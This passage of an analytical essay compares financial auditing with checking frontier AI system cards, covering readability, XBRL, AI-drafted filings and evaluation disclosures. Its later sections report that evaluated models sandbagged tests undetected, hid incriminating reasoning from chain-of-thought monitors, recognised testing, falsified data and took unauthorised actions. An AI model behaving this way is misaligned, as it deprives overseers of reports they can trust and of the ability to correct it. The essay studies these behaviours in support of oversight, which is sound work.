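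Knowledge of the industry also seems to help. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Financial report readability and audit fees*, found that listed Chinese companies with less readable reports paid higher audit fees. The link was weaker when the auditor had expertise in the client's industry or when the company's report was similar to others. An auditor who has valued a dozen mines probably needs less help from the next mining company's report.

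Yuan and colleagues trace the higher fees partly to longer audits and partly to information asymmetry. This comes closer than most research to saying that auditors charge more because they lack information about the client. But accounting researchers usually measure asymmetry among investors, who, unlike auditors, can't demand an explanation.

In Sigler and colleagues' study, experienced IT specialists partly offset the measured effects. Experience also helps financial analysts, who have no right to see a company's records. *The Effect of Accounting Reporting Complexity on Financial Analysts* uses Hoitash and Hoitash's measure and finds that analysts' forecasts were less accurate for more complex companies, but that the effect was smaller for analysts who had followed the company longer or covered fewer industries. Analysts were also less likely to cover complex companies.

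### Does complexity cause the extra work?

Complex companies may be riskier to audit. A manufacturer that operates in 30 countries and has just bought a competitor will publish a long report, but its auditor would have a lot to do even if the report were clear. Researchers try to account for this with statistical controls, which can reverse the results. In the raw figures of *Annual Report Readability and Corporate Audit Outcomes*, companies with larger files had slightly shorter audit delays and fewer changes of auditor. Larger files were linked to longer delays and more changes of auditor only after the researchers controlled for company size and other features.

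The usual controls may also miss much of what makes a company complex. Loughran (2019) measured complexity from the text of companies' reports and found that this measure explained audit fees better than the variables researchers had commonly used. If those variables miss some of a company's complexity, report length may reflect it, and part of the 19 per cent difference in fees would be a charge for auditing a complicated business.

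The working paper compares each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, and all three measures of readability still predicted higher fees and longer delays. But this test can't account for changes that affect both a company's report and its audit. A large acquisition, for example, will probably lead to a longer report and a bigger audit.

Auditors might also be reacting to managers who write badly on purpose. Choi and Kim (2025), in *Annual Report Discretionary Readability and Audit Effort*, used data on listed Korean companies from 2014 to 2020 to isolate the part of readability that managers appeared to choose. They found only partial evidence that auditors worked harder when this part was worse, and only at companies with weak governance, such as those whose chief executive also chaired the board. This suggests that much of the extra work in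 other studies is a response to ordinary complexity rather than obfuscation. Auditors may also have less reason to treat bad writing as a warning when a board can restrain its managers.

The audit can also affect the report. An auditor with a larger budget may have time to ask the client to rewrite a confusing note. In *Financial report readability and audit fees*, Xu, Fernando and colleagues (2019) used US data to estimate both effects together, and found that poor readability raised fees and that higher fees improved readability. Because higher fees make reports easier to read, a simple comparison of fees and readability would tend to understate how much poor readability raises fees. Their method depends on finding factors that affect fees but not readability, and others that affect readability but not fees, which is hard to guarantee.

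In a thesis, Altass also linked readability to fees and found that reports were less readable when the auditor had served longer. This might be because a familiar auditor no longer notices what confuses outsiders, or because companies grow more complicated over the years they keep the same auditor.

### When accounting rules became easier to find

Cause and effect would be easier to test if complexity fell for a reason unrelated to any one company. Something close to this happened in 2009, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, arranged more than 2,000 separate pronouncements by topic in a single Codification. A company that issued convertible debt (bonds that lenders can exchange for shares) had to consider more than 20 pieces of guidance before the change and only two sections after it. People looking up the rules on cash flow statements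 gained much less, because those rules had already been in one or two documents.

*Did the FASB Codification Reduce the Complexity of Applying U.S. GAAP?* (Binz, Hills and Kubic, 2023) used these differences to compare 26 accounting topics. Restatements fell more for topics where the rules had been more scattered and more voluminous. A fall across all topics might reflect a general improvement in accounting, but the larger fall in these topics is evidence that the Codification helped. Questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, followed a similar pattern.

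The result is stronger evidence of causation than the comparisons between companies. The financial crisis could have changed restatements generally, but it would explain this result only if it had affected the topics with scattered rules more than the others. The result is also somewhat surprising, because large audit firms already had their own systems for researching accounting questions. Binz and colleagues conclude that both the people preparing accounts and their auditors had struggled to find the right rules.

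Restatement counts don't show how much companies and auditors each improved. A company that finds the right rule makes fewer mistakes, so restatements fall even if its auditor is no better at catching them. The rules were also public all along, so complexity can lead to errors even when nobody withholds information, and a right of access would not have fixed this problem.

### What auditors still miss

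Hoitash and Hoitash found that complex companies restate their accounts more often than simple ones, which suggests that auditors' extra work does not fully offset complexity.

The auditor of a complex company can be better at finding errors than the auditor of a simple one and still leave more of them in the published accounts. Suppose a simple company's draft accounts contain 10 errors and its auditor catches 8, leaving 2. A complex company's drafts contain 30, and its auditor works longer and catches 25, leaving 5. The second auditor missed a smaller share of the errors, 17 per cent against 20. Researchers usually can't tell whether this has happened, because clients correct the errors auditors catch before publishing the accounts.

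Auditors' extra effort may also have limits. *Accounting reporting complexity, audit engagement partner mandatory rotation, and audit quality* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) found that more complex clients received better audits, but the improvement tailed off as complexity kept rising. Perhaps auditors assign more hours and better staff to difficult clients until they run out of either, or until the client refuses to pay for more.

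The evidence suggests that auditors with a right of access offset some of a client's complexity with longer hours and relevant expertise, and that clients bear much of the cost. These studies can't measure how much the auditors still don't know when they sign, because errors that nobody finds don't appear in the data.

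## What changes when technology carries the disclosure

Technology can be the format of a report, the system that generates its contents, or the product the report describes. Suppose the manufacturer with the doubtful £10 million debt publishes its accounts as a file that software can read, buys a program that predicts which distributors will pay, and starts selling machines that run on AI. The file changes how easily people can use the figures, but not the figures themselves. The program produces some of the figures, so the auditor has to check whether it works. The machines give the company new things to report, such as the cost of repairs when the AI fails.

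### How XBRL tagging works

The format that accounting researchers have studied most is XBRL. Each tag gives software a figure's name (total liabilities), its date (31 December 2010) and its currency (US dollars). As Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, explains, tags can also record how items relate, for example that total liabilities equal current plus non-current liabilities. The FASB maintains the dictionary of standard tags for US accounts. (Hoitash and Hoitash's measure of complexity counts the tags a company uses.)

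Without tags, an investor who wants to compare the debts of 50 companies has to copy figures out of 50 reports or pay a data company to do it. Data companies don't collect much of the detail in the footnotes. Tags let software copy the figures into a spreadsheet. This mostly makes information easier and cheaper to get. It also makes comparisons easier, but someone still has to judge what a debt means for the company.

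The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced tagging in phases. Companies with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands started in June 2009, those with more than $700 million a year later, and the rest in 2011. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had started tagging with those that had not. In its first year, a company had to tag each figure in the main statements but could put a single tag around each footnote. From the second year, it had to tag every number in the footnotes.

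### More numbers but harder prose

*The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers into their footnotes once they had to tag them, even though the SEC did not require them to disclose anything new. For an earlier working paper version, Blankespoor used a program to count the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports. The average tagging company added about 135 numbers, or roughly 7 per cent. Regulators had recently expanded the rules on financial instruments and derivatives, which could have caused some of the increase. When she controlled for how often footnotes mentioned these subjects, tagging companies still added about 112 more numbers than the others.

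Blankespoor argues that companies respond to attention. If few people have time to study footnotes, a company has little to gain by adding detail or to lose by omitting it. Once software can line up the same footnote from 50 companies, readers notice when one leaves something out. Her other results fit this explanation. Companies that were harder to analyse, for example because they operated in several industries, added about 160 numbers, compared with 80 for simpler ones. Companies with more analysts or institutional investors, who probably read the footnotes closely already, added about half as many numbers as companies with fewer.

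The count measures quantity, and extra numbers can hide an important figure as well as reveal one. The companies that tagged first were also much larger, with an average of $18.9 billion in publicly held shares, compared with $1 billion for the rest. Blankespoor found similar but weaker results when she compared companies closer in size.

*Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* (2021) also compares companies before and after the SEC's rule, and finds that the first adopters' annual reports became harder to read. The effect was concentrated among companies that were smaller, had more numbers to report or had more complex finances, and it lasted at least into the following year. The researchers think this probably happened because managers paid less attention to the ordinary version of the report, rather than because they disclosed more. Requiring one kind of disclosure may therefore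 lead companies to take less care with another.

### Who gained from tagging

The SEC hoped that tagging would help small investors catch up with professionals. One way to test this is to look at the bid-ask spread, the difference between the price at which a dealer will buy a share (say, $9.95) and the price at which it will sell one (say, $10.05). A dealer that suspects some customers know more than others widens the spread to cover what it expects to lose to the better-informed ones.

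Blankespoor examined the first year of XBRL reporting with Gregory Miller and Hal White. Around the publication of annual reports, spreads widened at companies that had adopted XBRL compared with companies that had not. Trading also fell, especially small trades. They think ordinary investors feared trading against professionals with the software and skill to use the tags. A file that anyone could download may therefore have increased information asymmetry, although the effects seemed to shrink somewhat in later years.

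Other studies found more favourable results. *The Effect of First Wave Mandatory XBRL Reporting* covers 428 US companies and reports that information efficiency improved and share prices became less volatile around filings. Bai, Sakaue and Takeda (2014), in *The Impact of XBRL Adoption*, found that spreads narrowed in Japan, where thousands of listed companies had to adopt the format at once. But when a whole market adopts a format at once, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time.

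In 2018 the SEC adopted a newer version, Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the ordinary report so that people and software can use the same document. According to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, more individual investors then opened annual reports, and spreads narrowed. Prices also drifted 3.5 to 5 per cent less in the 90 days after a report, which suggests investors absorbed the news sooner.

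*Reimagining Financial Reporting*, by Alzeer, Ramakrishnan and Che Hashim, reviewed 155 articles on XBRL and found similarly mixed results. Some articles reported less information asymmetry and shorter audit delays, while others reported more complex reporting and higher costs for small companies. The reviewers also warn that tagging errors can lead readers to misinterpret the data. The mixed record makes sense if a new format mainly helps people who have the tools to use it, and if Inline XBRL made those tools less necessary.

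Most of this evidence concerns investors. An auditor can already demand the company's ledgers as a spreadsheet, so public tags add little to what it knows about its own client, though they may help it compare the client with other companies.

### When technology produces the records

A system that generates a company's records affects the auditor more directly. One example is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is very hard to alter afterwards. This should save auditors some work, because they have less reason to worry that someone changed an entry. But an entry can be wrong from the start. If the manufacturer records its sale to the distributor but leaves out the private promise to take the goods back, the blockchain will preserve a misleading record. The auditor still has to test the information for accuracy and completeness.

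Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 13,259 firm-years of listed Chinese companies between 2015 and 2019 in *Do auditors charge clients with higher audit fees for blockchain investments?* They read 654 disclosures to separate companies that used blockchain in their operations from those that had only invested in it. Companies that used blockchain paid audit fees 18.1 per cent higher than companies without blockchain investments, or about 200,000 yuan more on an average fee of 1.1 million. Companies that had only invested paid 5 per cent more. The 18.1 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 160 firm-years.

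Chen and colleagues attribute the higher fees to greater audit risk and more work by the auditors. Their regression implies that blockchain investment raised fees by about 19 per cent if the audit firm had fewer than two clients in the IT industry, but by only about 5 per cent if it had at least two. Part of the difficulty was apparently that auditors lacked expertise, which they could acquire. Fees also rose more when news articles had mentioned the client's blockchain activities, so some of the increase may be a charge for the risks of public attention.

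Other systems have had different effects. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong IT capabilities strengthened companies' controls and lowered their audit fees, and other research that found users of cloud computing paid about 5 per cent more for audits. A new system can make records more reliable but harder for an auditor to understand, and both effects influence the fee.

### Why word counts are a weak measure of adoption

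Few companies publish a list of the AI systems they use, so many researchers count how often companies mention AI. *The Impact of Enterprise Digital Transformation on Audit Fees* does this for 12,279 firm-years of Chinese companies. Audit fees first rise with the number of AI terms and then fall. The estimated effect on fees is:

0.088 × AI − 0.009 × AI²

The curve peaks at 0.088 ÷ (2 × 0.009), or about 4.9. The coefficients suggest that the scale is in standard deviations, which would put the peak at about 48 mentions of AI in a year. The average company had 2.2. The falling part of the curve probably depends on a small number of companies that talk about AI constantly, many of which may sell it, so the curve is weak evidence that auditors charge extra for AI at first and less once a client has mastered it.

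Another reason for caution is that, in the same regression, larger companies pay lower fees when other factors are equal. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, which is more plausible because a larger company usually gives an auditor more to check. The study that ran the regression also attributes part of the effect to information asymmetry, which it measures through internal controls, corporate governance and the discretion managers use in calculating profit. None of these measures what an auditor knows, though they may affect how much it can find out.

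Mentions of blockchain had no significant link with fees in this study, whereas Chen and colleagues found a clear link after they read the disclosures and identified actual users. The samples and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that a word count can miss an effect that closer reading finds. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in fees for companies that merely mentioned blockchain, but this doesn't prove that auditors ignore such mentions. The estimated increase for these companies was 3.7 per cent, not far below the 5 per cent for companies that had only invested.

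An AI keyword in a corporate document may refer to a working system, a tentative plan, another organisation or an unrelated acronym. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) classified 185,551 corporate documents and had people check a sample. Only about 49 per cent of keyword matches were substantiated claims about the company's own AI. With the paper's full classification method, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

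Mentions of AI also follow fashion, so these errors are not random and matter more than random ones would. *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* (2026) covers 300 of the world's largest companies and finds no material link between how often they mentioned AI and short-term changes in revenue, profitability or employment. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 30,000 US filings in which mentions of AI risk grew steeply while descriptions of how companies would reduce the risk stayed generic. Its own findings on British annual reports are similar.

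### Reports that AI helps to write

Companies also use AI to help write their own disclosures. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. ON Semiconductor's finance chief described the new kind of request as "Write the whole section for me."

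It is hard to tell how common this is. *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*, an article on the communications trade site CommPRO, attributes up to 4.5 per cent of new disclosure text in 2024 to generative AI. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60 per cent of investor relations staff said they used AI at work. Both figures could be right, since people can use AI for research or editing without publishing what it writes.

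Researchers usually have to infer AI's involvement from the text itself. One clue is the stock phrasing that something is "not just" one thing but another. *Barron's* found it in 49 documents from large US companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025, as reported by Fortune (2026). But people wrote this way before chatbots did, and the broker Schwab insisted that a person had written the example attributed to it.

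Some evidence suggests that AI drafting makes reports easier to read but less useful. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences in which US companies described their risks between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38 per cent after the launch of ChatGPT. Sections written with more AI were on average shorter and more readable, but investors seemed to learn less from them. Because a percentage rise needs a starting level above zero, the method must have classified some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed, and some of those were probably written by people.

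If the result holds, a low Fog score will become an even worse guide to openness. A company used to need a good writer, or a manager who understood the subject, to write a clear paragraph about a risk, but a language model can write one from very little information.

The evidence from earnings calls is less worrying. *More Than Human* covers calls from 2015 to 2024 and finds that AI-generated language was more positive and sophisticated, but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to distort the market's view tended to use less AI-generated language. The two studies examine different material, and text can be uninformative without being deceptive.

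AI also seems to affect prepared text more than live answers. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, applied two commercial AI detectors to earnings calls from around the release of GPT-4 and found that AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. If the same is true of audits, an auditor may learn more about what managers understand from an interview than from a polished memorandum.

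Many investors now also use AI to read reports, so companies have a reason to write for it. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago says companies can word a disclosure so that language models respond favourably, and that he runs a class exercise on this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes an attempt to detect the practice by having ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions from 20 large US companies. The sample is small, and the scores come from the same kind of system that companies may be trying to influence.

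Using AI to read company reports could also discourage disclosure. Blankespoor found that companies disclosed more when tagging made reports easier to process. Bertomeu uses a mathematical model in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* to predict that they will strategically withhold more when AI does the processing. AI sometimes makes up information, which can conceal a company's silence. Users who know this also give less weight to some real disclosures, so companies gain less from making them. XBRL software does not conceal silence in this way because it only extracts the tagged figure.

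### AI in the process and AI in the product

A count of AI terms can fail to distinguish a bank that uses AI to match payments to invoices from a software company that sells an AI assistant. The bank has changed how it keeps its records, while the software company has changed its business and may have to estimate refunds, legal claims and how long customers will stay.

In *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, a paper still under review, Jaecheol Park, Pauline Wu, Rajesh Vijayaraghavan and Gene Moo Lee separate these cases. They studied US public companies from 2010 to 2022, measured AI adoption from the text of annual reports, and divided it into AI in internal processes and AI in products and services.

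They use a long-difference design, which compares changes over several years rather than the usual one. In a simple version, a researcher might ask whether audit fees grew faster from 2012 to 2018 at companies that adopted a lot of AI in that period than at other companies. The longer period gives auditors time to adjust. But like other comparisons of a company with itself, the design can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the company.

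Park and colleagues found that AI adoption overall was associated with better reporting discipline but no systematic change in audit fees. They suggest that AI saved auditors some work but also created risks that required more. When they separated AI used in internal processes from AI used in products, the internal uses were associated with lower audit fees and better reporting discipline. AI in products made reporting more complex and risky, and auditors responded with more monitoring and scrutiny.

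Companies with AI in their products were also more likely to restate their accounts later. Park and colleagues think this happened because auditors had become better at finding errors, since material misstatements did not become more likely. Restatements cover only the errors that someone finds. If a group of companies makes 100 errors and auditors later find 10, there are 10 restatements. If auditors look more closely and find 15 of the 100, restatements rise by half although the accounts are no worse.

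This explanation is plausible but not certain. AI products might cause more small errors, which would also raise restatements without raising material misstatements. Researchers usually learn of a material misstatement only after someone finds it, so better detection should tend to raise the number of known material misstatements too, unless people were already finding most of the serious errors. A restatement also means that the error reached the published accounts, so even if this explanation is right, auditors caught it late.

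The data end just as generative AI was becoming widespread, and the study's measure still depends on what companies chose to write. But separating AI by its use helps explain why studies of "AI adoption" can find almost any effect on fees.

### AI developers combine all three roles

At most companies, an auditor can examine these uses of technology separately. If the manufacturer's program predicts that a distributor will pay, the auditor can check the prediction against the bank's record of what the distributor later paid, without examining the machines the company sells.

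An AI developer may use a model to sort that model's own test results and draft its system card. The developer could also publish the results in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare developers. But the XBRL research suggests that a standard format can't ensure that the figures are correct and may benefit the best-equipped readers first.

When a developer uses one model for several tasks, a fault in the model can affect both the product and the evidence about it. For example, a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of dangerous answer may give such answers to customers and also fail to flag them when it reviews its own test results. A system card drafted from those results would match the records, but an auditor could learn little from the match because both depend on the same model.

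The audit risk model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a draft system card has an 80 per cent chance of containing a serious error before internal checks, and the auditor's own procedures miss one error in eight. If the developer's checks are independent of the AI model and miss 10 per cent of errors, audit risk is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.125, or 1 per cent. If the AI model does the checking and misses 60 per cent of errors that come from its own faults, audit risk for those errors is 6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the auditor would need procedures that miss only about one error in 48.

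## What a frontier AI system card tells an auditor

A system card is usually the most detailed public account of what a developer found when it tested a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports how the model handles harmful requests, how often it oversteps its instructions, how well people can monitor it, and how much it could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It also describes the safeguards around the model and summarises findings from outside evaluators.

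Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover more than a single release. In one that includes Claude Opus 4.6, the company assesses overall risk, reviews its past development and deployment decisions, and describes the benefits of its role as a frontier AI company. An auditor could check the facts behind those benefits, but an audit can't settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because that is partly a question of values.

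### Results, methods, judgements and promises

An auditor would have to check different statements in a card in different ways. OpenAI's card for Astra contains four kinds:

- Test results. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor could recount the flags or run the test again.
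- Descriptions of method. OpenAI took real tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to a certain point and had both models write the next turn, while another AI model simulated the responses of their tools. An auditor could read the code or watch a run.
- Risk judgements. OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, at the lower High level for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. An auditor would have to examine both the evidence and the criteria.
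- Promises. OpenAI will not accept further loss of its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that they behave as intended. An auditor can only check this later, and OpenAI doesn't state the limit.

The exact wording of a commitment also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described an earlier commitment as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability. Anthropic then corrected this to the original wording, "all future frontier models". An auditor who relied on the first version would have expected the commitment to cover more models, although the correction did not weaken the commitment itself.

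### OpenAI's judgement on AI research

OpenAI's self-improvement category covers how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI judged this with five tests: finding bugs in its research experiments, writing fast code for its own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model, and entering data science competitions.

The card's text links only the debugging test to a threshold. The test uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI reports that this is below its "indicative threshold" for High, but the text doesn't give that threshold's value.

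Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Astra would have needed to solve one more bug to cross a threshold of 80 per cent, or seven more to cross one of 95 per cent. OpenAI's statement would be true with either threshold, but much less reassuring if it were 80 per cent. Chance also matters because there were only 41 bugs. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval around Astra's score runs from about 63 to 88 per cent.

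All three parts of the auditor's gap apply here. Outsiders can't see the threshold, the bugs or the nine failures, and the system card doesn't state how many attempts the model had. The result is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra "performs strongly" at writing code for its hardware and beats GPT-5.6 Sol at small-scale training, but gives no rule for combining these results with the debugging score. Someone who has never run large AI experiments may not be able to tell whether the nine unsolved bugs are the kind that delay research.

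An auditor would probably have to check the result on OpenAI's own systems, because the test uses the company's internal experiments. Running the test again would confirm the score, but not that the model had tried its best. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. To confirm the judgement, the auditor would need the records of every attempt, the threshold and the date OpenAI set it. The result would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had chosen the threshold afterwards.

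OpenAI gives more of its reasoning on biology. It based the thresholds for its High level on the performance of human experts, and it publishes them. In one test, Astra had to find errors in laboratory procedures and scored 48.44 per cent, above a threshold of 36.4 per cent. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High. An outsider still can't verify the scores, but can follow how OpenAI got from them to its conclusion.

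### Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model

Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic assesses this risk for Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

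Anthropic's cards often compare a new model with an existing one. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This approach saves a lot of testing, and it is reasonable because a model that can do no more than its predecessor, and behaves no worse, should be about as safe.

A model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at something dangerous. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on many evaluations and beat it on some. Opus 5 was weaker at cyberattacks and biology, the areas of most concern, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This should reassure an auditor, but the auditor would still need to compare the two models skill by skill.

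The comparison also depends on the assessment of Fable 5. Financial auditors have a similar problem with a new client, because this year's accounts start from last year's closing balances and carry over any errors. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. An auditor of the Opus 5 card would have to ask whether the same incidents cast doubt on the assessment of Fable 5.

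Someone who reads only a label such as "very low" can also miss changes in risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model poses very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

Anthropic publishes its August 2026 risk report with redactions, so an auditor would first need the full version. The auditor would also need to know what Anthropic counts as a "concerning" property and check that Anthropic had reported all the relevant tests. To check this, the auditor would have to start from another record, such as logs of computing jobs, and see whether each test Anthropic ran appears in the card.

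### Comparison with financial reports

System cards have fewer measures in common than financial reports, which let an investor compare the total liabilities of two companies. Some tests appear in more than one developer's card. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring slightly after its previous card, and ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline. An auditor would have to check that both companies used the same version, scoring rules and number of attempts before comparing their scores.

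The same set of answers can produce different scores. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33 per cent, but it declined to answer some questions fully because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Counting those questions as correct raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent. OpenAI publishes both of its figures and cautiously uses the higher one. A developer that published only the lower figure would make its model look safer.

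Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that safety lacks the agreed specification that an audit requires. They give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The same data also supported the developer's reply that the tool was fair by another standard, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

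Financial auditors also consider whether a misstatement is material, meaning that it could influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. System cards have thresholds for how dangerous a model is, but not for how large an error in the card has to be before it matters. A mistake about one bug in OpenAI's debugging test would hardly matter if the danger threshold were 95 per cent, but could reverse the judgement if it were 80 per cent. An auditor therefore can't set a sensible materiality level for the score without knowing the danger threshold.

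AI developers sometimes correct their system cards, much as companies restate financial results. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a claim that the only data the model was trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, was the public training set. Anthropic had also used public test questions, though the reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. The log for Opus 4.8 replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget", which changes the reported limit on how much text the model could process or produce in one test. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of medical tests after finding that it had misconfigured the tests.

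These logs don't separate serious corrections from trivial ones. In the log for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists a change to footnote capitalisation alongside corrected scores. OpenAI's entry on the medical tests doesn't give the old figures, so a reader can't tell from the log how large the error was. As with companies' restatements, a long log may mean that someone checked the work carefully.

Annual accounts also show last year's figures next to this year's. OpenAI similarly prints GPT-5.6 Sol's results beside Astra's, but warns readers not to compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, datasets and grading methods change. Retesting an old model with the new method is a good solution, like restating last year's accounts under a new accounting rule. Outsiders can't always make the same comparison. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had to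 compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.5's because it lacked access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the longer version adds

System cards vary widely in length. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi contrasts Anthropic's "giant doorstops" with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which he calls "stingy". Both companies also publish shorter versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins with the same text as the full Astra card, and Anthropic (2026) provides summary tables on its Transparency Hub. These make the main points easier to find, but the complex detail in a full card, as in a company report, can provide useful information as well as obscure it.

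The overview of the Astra card states that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the full card, OpenAI explains that it judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to the monitoring system missing more misbehaviour.

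Suppose that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the system caught 73 of those cases, while it caught Astra 34 times. If it caught the same share of Astra's cases as of Sol's, Astra misbehaved about 47 times. If it caught only 34 per cent of them, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The second case is unlikely, because Astra also did better on tests of its actions. In simulated office tasks, it caused harmful or unauthorised outcomes 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for Sol. Astra is probably better behaved, but the flags alone don't establish by how much.

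The overview mentions both findings but omits that the first depends on reading the chain of thought. An auditor could learn this from the longer text and ask OpenAI how many cases its monitoring system misses for each model.

### The Transparency Index and audit cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which revised some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI.

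The index measures whether a company has published information, so a company could score well by publishing incorrect figures. A high score means that outsiders can see more information, but they may still be unable to interpret or check it.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluations come with an audit card to help outsiders interpret them. The card would report who the auditors were, what they evaluated, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the auditors had.

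The Astra card shows why this context matters. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Apollo had only three days for testing and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Astra's reasoning often showed that it recognised it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

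OpenAI's account of Apollo's work covers much of what an audit card would require, including the scope of the tests and Apollo's access. It doesn't state who paid for the work, whether OpenAI could change the findings or whether anyone else reviewed them. An audit card would make these omissions easier to notice, but someone would still have to check that the information on the card was true.

### How much to publish

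When developers publish more, people they did not choose can find mistakes. OpenAI benefited from such openness when it used SEC-bench Pro, a public test of how well models find flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. It found that the test's grading program could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, and reported an improvement to the test's maintainers. An outsider could not have checked OpenAI's private debugging test in this way.

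Developers also have good reasons to keep some details secret. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI told the software's maintainers but left the product names and attack details out of the card, because others could have exploited the flaws before they were fixed. It also left out its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, though it has shown some to selected outsiders. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and model designs.

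Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because later models may learn the answers in training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from the past and used that instead. Private tests avoid some of this contamination, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of them.

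This secrecy affects OpenAI's central judgement about Astra, that its safeguards are sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's leaders based this judgement on an internal Safeguards Report, and the card includes only a summary. An auditor with access to both documents could check whether the summary is fair, but the public has to trust OpenAI.

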